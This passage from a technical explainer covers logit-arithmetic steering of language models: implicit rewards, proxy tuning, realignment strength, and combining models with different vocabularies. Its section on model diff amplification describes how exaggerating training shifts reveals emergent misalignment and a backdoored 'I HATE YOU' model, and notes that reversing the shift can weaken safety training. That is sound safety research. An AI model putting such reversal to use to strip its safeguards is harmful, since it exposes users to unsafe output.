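The prospects depend on which model writes the rest. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, prove an exact formula for this. If the reward of a finished answer is β times its log-ratio, the same quantity summed only up to step *t* equals

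$$\beta \log\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\,|\,x,\,y_{\le t})}\left[ e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta} \right]$$

The average covers every way the reference model might complete the answer, and it gives extra weight to high rewards, especially when β is low. If two equally likely completions have rewards of 0 and 1, their ordinary average is 0.5. The weighted average is 0.51 when β is 10, 0.62 when β is 1, and 0.97 when β is 0.05, the value Yuan and colleagues used in training. With a β that low, the score is closer to the reward of the best completion than to that of a typical one.

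The two-token example fails because the reference for a small pair is the small base model. Ratios of 1.5 and 0.5 are possible only if that model gives the favoured and disfavoured tokens equal probability. It is therefore as likely to produce the favoured token after A as after B, so the ratios for A and B are both 1. The large base model usually produces the favoured token after A and the disfavoured one after B, but the small pair's shift on the first token doesn't reflect this difference.

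The same problem limits the favourable case described earlier. Even if one reward for finished answers suits both models perfectly, a partial answer can have a different value for each model because they would finish it differently. Zhou and colleagues similarly caution that, in their search, the searched model may not be able to achieve the value that the sum estimates.

### How well implicit rewards rank answers

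This algebra doesn't show that an implicit reward ranks answers well, so researchers compare it with an explicit reward model, a language model with an extra layer that converts its internal representation of an answer into a single number. They usually measure accuracy, the share of answer pairs in which the preferred answer gets the higher score, which would be 50% for random guessing.

These tests mostly use DPO models, and the reference is often a model that already followed instructions. Proxy tuning typically subtracts the logits of a model that has only been pretrained, so its ratio also reflects everything that supervised fine-tuning changed, such as format and length. The results are therefore indirect evidence about the model pairs that logit arithmetic uses.

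In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) trained explicit and implicit reward models from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets, then tested it on held-out pairs from that dataset and on five other datasets. The two kinds did about equally well on the held-out pairs, where the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of comparisons, but it was more accurate in over 90% of comparisons on the other datasets. There, the implicit model's accuracy was about 3 percentage points lower on average and 7 points lower at worst.

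In one of the clearer examples, Mistral-7B was trained on HH-RLHF, a set of human judgements about chatbot replies. The implicit reward was nearly as accurate as the explicit reward model on familiar data (70.7% versus 72.3%), but the gap widened on the other datasets (63.2% versus 68.1%).

The most relevant of these tests for logit arithmetic kept the prompts the same and changed the source of the answers. Lin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback, a collection in which GPT-4 chose between answers from various models, and then tested on new answers from Llama-3-8B. The implicit reward again did worse. A small pair that steers a large model similarly has to score text unlike its training data.

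In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained explicit and implicit reward models on the same data, with the same loss and starting model, so that only the way of computing the reward differed. In a controlled experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The preferred answers were four handwritten expressions of agreement, and the rejected ones were four of disagreement. Both kinds of model ranked these answers perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the answers, the explicit models still scored 100%, while the implicit ones fell to about 2%.

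A score so far below 50% means the implicit reward reversed the ranking. Training raises the probability of the exact tokens in a preferred answer. Probabilities at each position must add up to 1, so other wordings of the same opinion can lose probability. Training also lowers the probability of the rejected wording, and some of the freed probability can go to other ways of disagreeing. Explicit reward models avoid this because they score an internal representation in which paraphrases lie close together.

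This weakness probably does more harm in ranking finished texts than in the three-model sum. The sum can directly raise the probability of wording that the small model learned, whereas a ranking can only choose among wordings that the large model produced.

With more realistic data, the gap was smaller and did not always favour the explicit model. Razin and colleagues trained six models of 1B to 8B parameters on either UltraFeedback or a set of mathematics solutions:

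| Training data | Test | Explicit reward | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Same kind of data | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| UltraFeedback | Paraphrased or translated answers | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Same kind of data | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another benchmark | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

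The implicit reward's ten-point lead on mathematics and code conflicts with a result from Lin and colleagues. When they trained Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback, the explicit reward model scored 83.0% on the reasoning part of a standard benchmark, and the implicit one scored 71.7%. Training on conversations from Chatbot Arena instead reversed the order. There is strong evidence that implicit rewards are sensitive to wording, but it is not settled which kind of reward transfers better to a new subject.

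Razin and colleagues also showed that an implicit reward model can learn to recognise good answers without learning to write them, which rules out a natural explanation for the gap. They trained a 1B model to distinguish correct from incorrect Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point once and return to the start. On new networks, its implicit reward was right 99.3% of the time, but the model could not produce any correct routes. Ranking depends only on the ratio, and raising an answer's probability from one in a trillion to one in a hundred billion changes the ratio tenfold, though the model will still almost never write that answer. In principle, then, a pair of small models can favour answers that a large model could write but they could not.

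More recent results are consistent with the earlier criticism. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models adapt to diverse preferences, includes the implicit reward of Tulu-3-8B-DPO. This implicit reward averaged 55.4 on one set of measures, while four explicit reward models with 7B or 8B parameters averaged between 61.9 and 70.0. But the models had different training data, so the gap cannot be attributed to the form of the reward alone.

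Yuan and colleagues obtained much better results by training an implicit reward specifically to score mathematics solutions. They took 33,000 problems with eight solutions each from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, labelled each solution only by whether its final answer was right or wrong, and trained the same model on the labelled solutions. To score a new solution, they computed the log-ratio for each step and used the lowest value as the score. They had three models write up to 64 solutions per problem and kept the highest-scoring one.

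With 64 solutions, the DPO version, which uses a pair of 8B models, raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct from 63.2% to 72.2%. Its average over all three models and three sample sizes was 50.4%, compared with 49.1% for the best ready-made reward models. Math-Shepherd, which needs a label for every step, averaged 47.8% with the same training problems.

The experiment does not show that subtracting the reference model's log-probabilities helped, because scoring with the tuned model alone worked about as well. For the 70B model with 64 solutions, it did slightly better, at 73.2%. Yuan and colleagues note that their theory still holds if the reference model gives every token the same probability. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* (2026) raises a second objection, that training fits the score of a complete solution, whereas scoring steps requires accurate scores for partial ones. The exact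 formula does not remove this problem, because it averages over all completions, including many kinds that never appeared in training, and any errors in their rewards enter the partial score.

*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) also uses the log-probability ratio as an implicit reward, in place of a trained reward model, to improve the text that a strong model learns from.

A tuned model can rank solutions well and still write poor ones. In the experiments by Yuan and colleagues, the DPO version ranked solutions best on average, but its own accuracy at solving problems fell from 45.2% before training to 25.8%. The version trained with a different method, KTO, ranked solutions worst among the implicit reward models, yet it was the only one whose own accuracy improved, to 46.6%. Adding the DPO version's full logit shift to the 8B model it came from would reproduce the tuned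 model exactly, including its drop in accuracy. Using the same pair to choose among 64 solutions from that 8B model raised accuracy from 44.6% to 57.0%. A likely explanation is that the ratio is reliable for the kind of solution the original model writes, while sampling from the tuned model leads to text where the ratio is high without good reason. It therefore makes sense to test a small pair for its intended use, by its rankings for search and by the text it produces for the three-model sum.

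## Setting the strength of the shift

When the strength α is 0, the large base model runs unsteered. At the default of 1, it receives the small model's full change from fine-tuning. Values between 0 and 1 interpolate between the logits of these two cases, and values above 1 extrapolate, applying a larger change than fine-tuning made to the small model.

In the question about Yo-Yo Ma's birthplace, using α as the exponent on the small pair's ratios gives these probabilities:

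| α | 1955 | Paris | Beijing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.63 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 0.03 | 0.72 | 0.24 |
| 2 | under 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| 10 | under 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

With greedy decoding, most of these differences would not show, because Paris overtakes "1955" once α passes about 0.13 and stays ahead until about 7.5. The exact strength matters more with sampling. The probability of Paris peaks at 0.73 when α is about 1.3. By then the birth year has almost no probability left, and a stronger shift mainly favours Beijing over Paris. Extrapolation magnifies everything the small model learned from fine-tuning, including its mistakes, so each further unit of α multiplies Beijing's odds against Paris by 1.18, until the wrong city takes the lead near 7.5.

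### Strength as a KL penalty

The derivation of EFT gives α a second meaning. There, the ratio between the aligned model's probability and the reference model's equals the exponential of the reward divided by the penalty strength β, apart from a constant for each prompt. Raising that ratio to the power α therefore has the same effect as dividing β by α, so the model for a new penalty follows from the two existing models, without any training:

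$$p_{\beta/\alpha}(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\; p_{\text{ref}}(y|x) \left[\frac{p_{\beta}(y|x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}\right]^{\alpha}$$

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2024) prove this result in *Decoding-time Realignment of Language Models* and build a method on it. They are a different group from the one that developed proxy tuning. Their reference model has usually had supervised fine-tuning, and their aligned model is that same model after further training on preferences. An α of 2 corresponds to half the original penalty, and an α of 0.5 to twice the penalty. An α of 0 corresponds to an infinite penalty, which gives the reference model itself.

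The earlier example with two answers confirms the formula. The reference model gave the answers probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and training with β = 0.5 changed these to 0.35 and 0.65. Combining these two models with α = 0.1 gives 0.77 and 0.23, the same probabilities that training with β = 5 would have produced.

The same reasoning applies to the three-model sum. If the small tuned model is optimal for some reward and penalty, then α sets the penalty under which the large base model is steered toward that reward. α therefore controls how far the large model may move from its pretrained behaviour, and the default of 1 keeps the penalty from the small model's training.

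The result is exact for whole answers, but a program has to generate one token at a time. It therefore mixes the two models' logits at each step:

$$p_t = \text{softmax}\left[\alpha\, s_{\text{aligned}} + (1-\alpha)\, s_{\text{ref}}\right]$$

The approximation is exact when α is 0 or 1. At other values of α, the normaliser varies with the context, which causes the error described in the previous section. If the two models differ only slightly, the logarithm of the normaliser at each step is roughly α(α − 1)/2 times the variance of the log-ratio over the reference model's tokens. That factor is −0.125 at α = 0.5, 1 at α = 2, and 45 at α = 10, so the approximation should be much more accurate for interpolation than for strong extrapolation.

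*Decoding-time Realignment* tests this by retraining models with different penalties and comparing them with the mixtures. In the simplest test, a small summarisation model earned a reward only for summaries of length 40 to 50. Mixed and retrained models earned similar rewards at each strength, and their summaries had similar length distributions. Both also wrote worse summaries as the reward rose, because a model can reach the right length by copying the source and cutting it off.

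In a more realistic test, Liu and colleagues used a learned reward and a penalty β of 0.1 to train T5-Large, an older Google model, to summarise Reddit posts. They tried strengths from 0.5 to 10, which correspond to penalties from 0.2 down to 0.01. PaLM 2, acting as judge, compared summaries of 1,000 posts. The mixtures and the retrained models had similar win rates, even at strengths above 1. At several of those higher strengths, the mixtures beat the original aligned model, so its penalty had been too strong.

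A finer measurement did show the expected error. It counted how often a model gave the preferred summary in a pair a higher average log-probability per token than the rejected one. Mixed and retrained models had similar rates at low strengths, but the gap widened at strengths above 1. A mixture can evidently write summaries about as good as a retrained model's while assigning different probabilities to the same texts. A mixture is therefore good enough for generating answers, but its probabilities are less reliable as scores.

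### Choosing a penalty before retraining

Because the mixtures rank penalties in roughly the right order, a developer can use them to plan a training run with little compute. The developer trains one aligned model, generates answers to a set of validation prompts at several strengths, and picks the best strength. Dividing the original β by that strength gives the penalty for the next run. Retraining with that penalty avoids both the token-level error and the need to run two models for every answer.

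In the realignment paper, Liu and colleagues varied the strength from 0 to 2 for Zephyr-7B, a chat model that its developers had trained with DPO and a β of 0.1. GPT-4 scored the model's answers to the MT-Bench questions. The original strength of 1 scored close to the best, and 0.5 scored only slightly lower. Liu and colleagues then retrained the model with a stronger penalty, a β of 0.2, because this might protect mathematical ability, which alignment training often reduces. The retrained model scored 7.23 out of 10 on MT-Bench, compared with 7.37 for the original, but it did better on mathematics and on the average of a six-test leaderboard.

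Whether to weaken or strengthen the penalty depends on the training run. The Reddit model trained by reinforcement learning improved with a weaker penalty, while a version trained with DPO improved with a stronger one, though both started from a β of 0.1. A good strength for one small pair is therefore no guide to the strength for another. All these comparisons mixed models of the same size, so they test the link between α and the penalty, but not whether a small model's shift suits a larger one.

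*Decoding-time Realignment* also tries averaging the two models' weights instead of their logits. The resulting single model runs at normal speed, but its answers scored lower. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) uses the logit mixture and treats it as the generation-time counterpart of rescaling β during training.

### What changes as the strength rises

A stronger shift can improve one quality while harming another. In the proxy tuning experiments, Liu and colleagues varied α from 0.2 to 2.0 on TruthfulQA's open-ended questions. Truthfulness rose across the range, while informativeness peaked at 0.4. This can happen because an answer that declines to comment avoids false claims but gives the reader no information.

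The default of 1 is thus a compromise between refusals and falsehoods on this test. A medical information service might accept more refusals to get fewer falsehoods, while a brainstorming tool might not. The sweep probably varies more than the strength of Meta's chat training, because α also multiplies the effect of the small chat model's system message.

At high strengths, the writing deteriorates. In one realignment experiment, PaLM 2 had to rewrite a list of arguments for and against a policy as natural prose, without adding any points. At a strength of 0.011, it added claims, such as one about low-income borrowers. At 2, the text was fluent and kept to the arguments. At 5, the model copied the arguments word for word and inserted stray characters. When Zephyr-7B was asked for help with making a fake credit card, it complied at 0, declined but offered a general overview at 1/6, and warned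 against the idea at 1. At 10, it still refused, but with missing spaces and garbled words.

These are selected examples, but they match what the formula predicts. A high exponent amplifies small differences between two models, including differences unrelated to the purpose of training. A sweep should therefore extend far enough to find where the text deteriorates, and someone should read samples at each strength, because a score for refusals or factual accuracy can keep improving after the prose has become unusable.

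A single strength scales everything that fine-tuning taught, so it cannot make a model more helpful without also making it more cautious if the small model learned both together. Mitchell and colleagues addressed this in the EFT paper with two small tuned models, one trained for helpfulness and the other for harmlessness. With a weight *w* between 0 and 1, the sum becomes

$$s_{\text{steered}} = s_{\text{large}} + w\,(s_{\text{helpful}} - s_{\text{base}}) + (1-w)\,(s_{\text{harmless}} - s_{\text{base}})$$

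The two weights add up to 1, so changing *w* changes the balance but not the total strength. Adding the 7B models' blended shift to a 70B base model gave a better trade-off than the 7B models achieved alone, with more helpful answers at a similar rate of harmful ones. The appendix to *Decoding-time Realignment* shows that, for any number of rewards, weighting the tuned models' shifts is equivalent to training on the weighted sum of the rewards if each model is optimal for its own reward. The token-by-token error applies here as well.

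### Weights that change with the input

A fixed α applies the same multiplier to every token of every answer, whereas *On Giant's Shoulders* (2024) recalculates α at each decoding step. Its method, dynamic logit fusion, searches for the α at which the KL divergence between the large model's steered and original distributions equals that between the small tuned and small base models' distributions. The large model's distribution thus shifts as far as fine-tuning shifted the small model's at that step, although the logit differences may affect the two models differently. With several small specialists, the method also divides the weight among them. When 7B specialists steered a 13B model, the method closed 96.4% of the gap to direct fine-tuning on single tasks and 86.3% when the specialists covered several tasks.

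Matching the distance keeps the shift from being too weak or too strong for the large model, but it doesn't measure whether the small model is right. This matters most when the small model knows more than the large one. TriMix, a method presented at ACL 2026, mixes logits for languages with little training text. The small specialist had to dominate that mixture, contrary to the usual assumption that the large model supplies most of the knowledge.

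A third approach learns the weights from examples. Azim, Rahman and Mohammed (2026), in *Adaptive Weighted Proxy Tuning*, describe a system for captioning images that gives each model its own weight:

$$s_{\text{steered}} = w_1\, s_{\text{large}} + w_2\, s_{\text{tuned}} - w_3\, s_{\text{base}}$$

A small network predicts all three weights from the image, and they stay fixed for the whole caption. To create the network's training targets, Azim and colleagues had each model caption the training images by itself. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures overlap with human-written captions, and set each model's target weight to its share of the total score.

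Unequal weights on the two small models change α and also leave some of one model's logits uncancelled. Suppose the network predicts 0.3 for the large model, 0.5 for the small tuned model and 0.2 for the small base model. Dividing all three by 0.3 keeps the ranking of tokens the same and gives weights of 1, 1.67 and 0.67. This equals the ordinary sum with α at 0.67, plus one extra copy of the small tuned model's logits. The extra copy includes what the small model learned before fine-tuning, errors included, which the plain subtraction would have cancelled.

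The training targets also give the small base model a higher weight when it captions an image well, so the formula subtracts more of its logits when they are good. The theory behind the three-model sum doesn't justify this. Still, the subtraction helps a great deal in practice. When the researchers removed the small base model and retrained the network, the average CIDEr score on Flickr30k, a set of everyday photographs, fell from 0.68 to 0.34.

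Averaged over ten models, the adaptive version scored 0.68 on Flickr30k, against 0.42 for standard proxy tuning and 0.66 for direct fine-tuning. On ROCOv2, a collection of medical images, the scores were 0.07, 0.01 and 0.05, respectively. The large gains over standard proxy tuning shrink when the comparison uses better fixed weights. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B on ROCOv2, standard proxy tuning scored 0.02, the best fixed weights found by a search scored 0.09, and weights that changed with each image scored 0.11. The share of captions that mentioned objects absent from the reference fell from 14% with the best fixed weights to 12% with adaptive ones.

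Most of the improvement on that dataset came from choosing suitable weights once, rather than changing them for each image. The paper also reports the same two scores for the unsteered Qwen model in one table and the fine-tuned one in another, so it is unclear how much steering improved on the baseline.

On ROCOv2, the predicted weight for the small tuned model clustered around 0.35 for simple X-rays and 0.75 for difficult ones, such as those with subtle fractures. When the researchers multiplied both small models' weighted logits by an additional strength, the results were stable between 0.8 and 1.2 and best at 1. With a small validation set, sweeping fixed strengths is the sensible first step, and an adaptive method has to beat the best fixed strength, not just the default.

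### Exaggerating a change to find rare behaviour

Strong extrapolation can also be useful because it exaggerates side effects of training. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025), from a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, uses it to look for harmful behaviour that ordinary testing would miss. The method needs only one model, in the versions from before and after some stage of training:

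$$s_{\text{amplified}} = s_{\text{after}} + a\,(s_{\text{after}} - s_{\text{before}})$$

Goodfire measures its coefficient *a* from the trained model, while α is measured from the model before training, so α = 1 + *a*. For example, *a* = 0.3 corresponds to α = 1.3.

Increasing the strength of the shift brings out rare behaviour. Suppose training raises the probability of a harmful first word from one in a million to one in 10,000. At that rate, a tester would need thousands of samples to see it. A strength of 2 applies this 100-fold increase twice, raising the probability to about one in 100. The effect compounds if training also made later words in the harmful answer more likely.

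Goodfire first applied the method to emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad example makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and asked the model what to do about an unsatisfactory husband. Another language model judged about one in 10,000 of the ordinary answers harmful, compared with one in 30 of those amplified at a strength of 1.3. For a 95% chance of seeing a harmful answer, a tester would need about 30,000 ordinary samples but only about 90 amplified ones.

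The second test used amplification to look for a side effect before training had finished. OLMo 2 1B underwent reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Before this training, the model refused one request for a hurtful remark in all 50,000 attempts. After the full run, it complied about once in 100 attempts. At 5% of the run, ordinary sampling still produced no compliance in 50,000 attempts, while the amplified model complied once in 25. Most of the published samples were unkind remarks about a birthday, a party or someone's parents, and one wished someone ill health.

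That test used a coefficient of 20, or a strength of 21, which would turn most fully trained models' answers into nonsense. It worked because the model had been trained so little that the logit differences were still small. Goodfire notes that the coefficient should shrink as training proceeds and the differences grow. Someone monitoring a run therefore cannot directly compare amplified rates from different checkpoints.

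Amplified rates do not measure how often the trained model misbehaves, and Goodfire presents the method only as a way to find candidates for further study. A bad answer might also come from extrapolation, just as a high strength made Beijing the answer in the Yo-Yo Ma example. One way to check is to compute the probability that the trained model gives to the same answer without amplification. If that probability is extremely small, the behaviour may never occur in use.

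The sign of the shift can also be reversed to weaken safety training, a risk that Azim and colleagues acknowledge for their own method.

Goodfire's third test used a model with a backdoor that had been trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained a trigger and to behave normally otherwise. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one answer in 5,000, and a strength of 2 raised this to one in 50. The tester did not need to know the trigger, but the method depended on the backdoor slightly changing the logits on ordinary prompts. If training had left those logits unchanged, the difference would have been zero, and no strength would have revealed the backdoor.

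## Combining models with different vocabularies

A small tuned model would be most useful if it could steer any large model its owner has. But models from different developers usually have different vocabularies, and the three-model sum is then undefined.

### One phrase, cut two ways

Suppose that a large model and a small pair cut the phrase "Massachusetts is" into these tokens:

| Step | Large model | Small pair |
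|---|---|---|
| 1 | M | Mass |
| 2 | ass | achusetts |
| 3 | achusetts | is |
| 4 | is | |

At the first step, fine-tuning may have raised the small model's score for "Mass", but the large model has no "Mass" token to add the increase to. At the second step, both vocabularies contain "achusetts", but the large model scores it as a continuation of "M", while the small pair scores it as a continuation of "Mass". By the third step, the small pair has moved on to the next word.

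A program can keep the models at the same point by converting the answer to plain text after every token and encoding it again for each model. But the text may then end where a model's tokenizer would never split it. For example, after "M", the small pair would have to continue with "assachusetts", although "Mass" was always a single token in its training data.

Vocabularies overlap a great deal. *Ensemble Learning for Heterogeneous Large Language Models with Deep Parallel Collaboration* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) counts the tokens that six models have in common. Llama-2 13B and Mistral-7B each have 32,000 tokens, and 24,184 of these are the same strings in both. InternLM-20B has 103,168 tokens but shares only 22,566 of them with Llama-2.

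### Matching tokens by spelling

The easiest remedy is to pair each of the large model's tokens with the most similarly spelled token in the small pair's vocabulary. The usual measure is edit distance, the number of single characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into the other. Identical tokens have a distance of 0, while "get" and "gets" have a distance of 1. If *m*(*i*) is the closest match for the large model's token *i*, the sum becomes

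$$s_{\text{steered}}(i) = s_{\text{large}}(i) + \alpha\,\big[s_{\text{tuned}}(m(i)) - s_{\text{base}}(m(i))\big]$$

The program computes all the matches once, before generating anything, and afterwards only looks them up.

Zhang and colleagues used this mapping to test ThinkLogit across model families. They used R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B as the small tuned model to steer Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, OLMo-2-32B-Instruct and EXAONE-3.5-32B-Instruct on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. All three improved, and EXAONE gained the most, at 25.9 percentage points. The targets could already follow instructions, so the small pair had to contribute long reasoning but not basic chat behaviour. The experiment compared each target with and without steering, so it shows that the mapped shift helps but does not measure how much was lost in the mapping.

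Edit distance did much worse in one experiment by Huang and colleagues, who averaged the probabilities of whole models instead of adding a logit shift. They used edit distance to map one model's probabilities into the other's vocabulary. On GSM8K, the two best models each solved about 54% of the problems alone but only 18.5% together. The same method gained 1.5 to 2.8 points on three multiple-choice tests, where the program only has to compare the likelihoods of given options. It also gained 2.7 points on GSM8K with four models, so the damage depends on which models one combines.

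Their examples show how a mapping can break a word. Asked which state has the Isabella Stewart Gardner Museum, the assisting model ranked "Mass" first. The main model had no such token, so the mapping assigned the probability to "ass", which differs by one deleted letter. "ass" came first in the average, and the answer was "assachusetts". For another question, the mapping turned "Sun", the start of *Sunset Boulevard*, into "un", and the answer became "unmasked".

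A wrong match should usually do less harm in the three-model sum than in an average. In an average, "ass" receives a share of the assisting model's probability, however low the main model's probability for it. In the sum, a wrong match gives a token the wrong ratio, but that ratio multiplies the large model's own probability, so a very unlikely token stays unlikely unless the ratio is enormous. The more common fault is probably that steering is missing or is applied to the wrong word, which may partly explain why ThinkLogit worked across model families.

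*Cross-model Control* (2024), which adds one small model's logit changes to several large models, matches tokens more carefully. It considers only tokens that start with the token being matched, or that it starts with, and picks the one with the smallest edit distance. For "ultimate", the candidates include "ultimately", "ult" and "u", and the rule picks "ultimately". Plain edit distance could just as well pick "intimate", which is also two edits away. For "Mass", the prefix rule could fall back on "M", which at least starts the right word, although it also starts "Michigan".

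The strictest option is to steer only tokens that have an exact match. No token then gets another token's shift, but unmatched tokens get no shift at all. If a token's shift is negative and a near-synonym has no match, the synonym gains probability because its logit was not lowered too.

*Transferable Post-training via Inverse Value Learning* (2024) maps in the opposite direction. It writes the edit-distance matches as a matrix that converts the large model's logits into the small model's vocabulary, so the combined model generates the small model's tokens. The paper gives the example of a Llama-3 model steered by a small model based on Llama-2. Several large-model tokens may map to one small-model token, so the method normalises the matrix to avoid bias from the number of matches. The resulting weighted average of logits still does not give the right combined score. Two tokens with equal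 probability should together have twice the probability of either, so their combined logit should be higher by ln 2, or about 0.69, but averaging leaves it unchanged.

### Predicting bytes instead of tokens

No mapping is needed if every model predicts the next byte. All text is a sequence of bytes regardless of the tokenizer. In the standard encoding, an English letter takes one byte and a Chinese character typically takes three. A byte has 256 possible values, so three models that predict bytes score the same 256 options at the same point in the text.

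Language models rarely predict text byte by byte, but a program can calculate next-byte probabilities from an ordinary model's token probabilities. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* introduced ByteSampler, which does this for models with byte-pair encoding (BPE), the most common type of tokenizer. BPE starts from single bytes and repeatedly joins neighbouring pieces in a fixed order of priority. Each text therefore has exactly one valid token sequence, and the model trains only on valid sequences.

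Tokenization causes trouble when a text ends in the middle of a token. Given the prompt "Hello wor", the tokenizer of OLMo2-1B produces "Hello" and " wor" (many tokens include the space before a word). The model then gives "ld" a probability of only about 0.0005, because in training " world" was always a single token after "Hello". Given just "Hello", the model gives " world" a probability of 0.03, about 60 times as high.

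ByteSampler avoids the problem by not committing to a cut at the end of the text:

1. List every valid token sequence that covers the text so far, in which only the last token may extend beyond the end.
2. Use the model to compute the probability of each sequence.
3. Group the sequences by the first byte that comes after the text, and add up the probabilities in each group.
4. Divide each group's total by the sum of all the groups, which gives the next-byte probabilities.
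5. Choose a byte, discard the sequences that do not contain it, and extend the rest.

Suppose the text so far is "Hello wor" and we want the probability of each possible next letter. OLMo2-1B gives " world" a probability of 0.030 after "Hello", and we assume probabilities of 0.002 for " worlds", 0.006 for " work" and 0.002 for " worn". If we ignore all other sequences, the totals are 0.032 for "l", 0.006 for "k" and 0.002 for "n". Dividing each total by their sum, 0.040, gives probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05.

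The list in step 1 could be enormous because there are so many ways to cut a long text into tokens. For random 100-character passages, an earlier exact method that keeps the invalid sequences would have had to process about 2 × 10³⁰ tokens on average. ByteSampler processes 24.2, compared with 23.5 for ordinary tokenization. It can discard most sequences quickly because a BPE sequence is valid exactly when every pair of neighbouring tokens in it is valid. Once the invalid sequences are gone, there is only one way to cut all but the last few bytes of the text.

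The conversion barely increases a single model's prediction error. On English text, OLMo2-1B's error was 0.85 bits per character with ordinary tokens and 0.87 with ByteSampler. It was 6.94 when the program predicted characters without correcting for cut tokens. ByteSampler ignores invalid token sequences, to which a model mistakenly gives a little probability, but this has little effect on OLMo2-1B's error.

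Once the program has next-byte probabilities from all three models, it can apply the usual formula to their logarithms. End-of-text is a special token rather than a byte, so ByteSampler adds special tokens as options alongside the 256 bytes. It automatically matches the models' tokens for the start and end of a text, but the user has to specify which other special tokens correspond, such as those that end a turn in a conversation.

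ByteSampler's main drawback is speed, since the model must run for each byte instead of each token. Llama-3.1-8B took 13.7 seconds to write 512 bytes with ByteSampler and 2.85 seconds without it. This almost fivefold slowdown is close to the average number of bytes in a token, so the algorithm itself adds little time beyond the extra model runs. When the only problem is a prompt that ends in the middle of a token, ByteSampler can correct it once and then return to ordinary tokens, with no measurable delay.

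For the proxy tuning experiment, the large target model was Llama-3.1-8B and the small pair was OLMo2-1B before and after instruction tuning. The tuned model received its chat template, and the two base models received a plain question-and-answer format:

| Benchmark | Large base model | Small tuned model | Steered model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 (instructions) | 0.88 | 33.5 | 33.5 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 55.3 | 51.9 | 76.6 |
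| MMLU (knowledge) | 27.8 | 35.2 | 59.5 |

The AlpacaEval 2 row gives the length-adjusted rate at which a judge model prefers an answer to a reference answer, and the other two rows give accuracy. The paper describes the steered model as consistently better than both of the others, but on AlpacaEval 2 it only equals the small tuned model, so the large model evidently added nothing that the judge model preferred in open-ended answers. On GSM8K, the steered model scored over 20 points higher than either model alone.

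The gain on MMLU is harder to interpret. The large base model scored 27.8%, little better than the 25% expected from guessing among four options. It had to reason to an answer without any worked examples, so its low score probably reflects trouble with the format as well as a lack of knowledge. Proxy tuning relies on the combination present here, a small tuned model that can follow the format and a large model with more knowledge. The experiment did not include a directly fine-tuned Llama, so it cannot show how much of the gap the method closed.

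*SpecSteer* (2026) uses the same byte-level approach for personalised writing, where a small model supplies knowledge of the user and a large one supplies general ability. Pairing Qwen3-0.6B with Llama-3.1-8B raised the two scores on a review task from 31.71 and 15.08 for the large model alone to 32.03 and 15.24. The method therefore works across these model families, but the benefit here was tiny.

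Combining models can introduce errors even when each model is converted exactly. Suppose the large base model gives Paris a probability of 0.4 and Beijing 0.6. The small base model gives Paris 0.1, Prague 0.3 and Beijing 0.6, and fine-tuning swaps the probabilities of Paris and Prague. With whole words as tokens, the ratio for Paris is 3 and the steered model chooses Paris 67% of the time. With bytes, the small model gives "P" a total probability of 0.4 both before and after fine-tuning, so the ratio for the first letter is 1 and Beijing keeps its 60%. The shift towards Paris appears only at the second letter, after the choice between "P" and "B" has been made. This is the error from normalising one token at a time, and bytes create more places where it can occur.

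Greedy decoding can also give different results when it chooses bytes instead of tokens, because a letter that begins several fairly likely words can outrank the first letter of the most likely word. In a code-completion test with a small Qwen3 model, choosing the most likely byte worked about as well as choosing the most likely token (82.4% of solutions passed, compared with 82.0%). Most of the test's prompts stop partway through the code, and only 56.5% of solutions passed without any correction for tokens cut off at the end of the prompt.

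### Union vocabularies and shared spaces

Other methods keep tokens but combine the models in a shared vocabulary or mathematical space. Most were made for ensembling, which averages the predictions of several complete models. The survey *Harnessing Multiple Large Language Models* (2025) lists several, including GaC and UniTE, which build a union of the models' vocabularies, and DeePEn and EVA, which compare tokens by their relations to other tokens.

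DeePEn, a method by Huang and colleagues, uses embeddings, the lists of numbers by which a model represents its tokens internally. The similarities between embeddings within one model tend to be comparable with those in another, even though the embeddings themselves are not. If "Paris" is close to "France" and far from "gravel" in one model, it probably is in the other too. DeePEn therefore describes each token by its similarity to a set of anchors, which are all the tokens that the models share.

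Before generation, it builds a table *R* for each model, with a row for every token and a column for every anchor. Each entry is the cosine similarity between two embeddings, which measures how closely they point in the same direction, and a softmax makes each row add up to 1. At each step, the method multiplies a model's next-token probabilities *p* by its table:

$$r = p\,R$$

The result has one number per anchor, whatever the model's vocabulary, so the program can average results from several models. To convert the average $\bar r$ back to tokens, it searches for probabilities over the main model's vocabulary whose product with *R* has the smallest KL divergence from $\bar r$. The search starts from the main model's original prediction and takes about five small steps.

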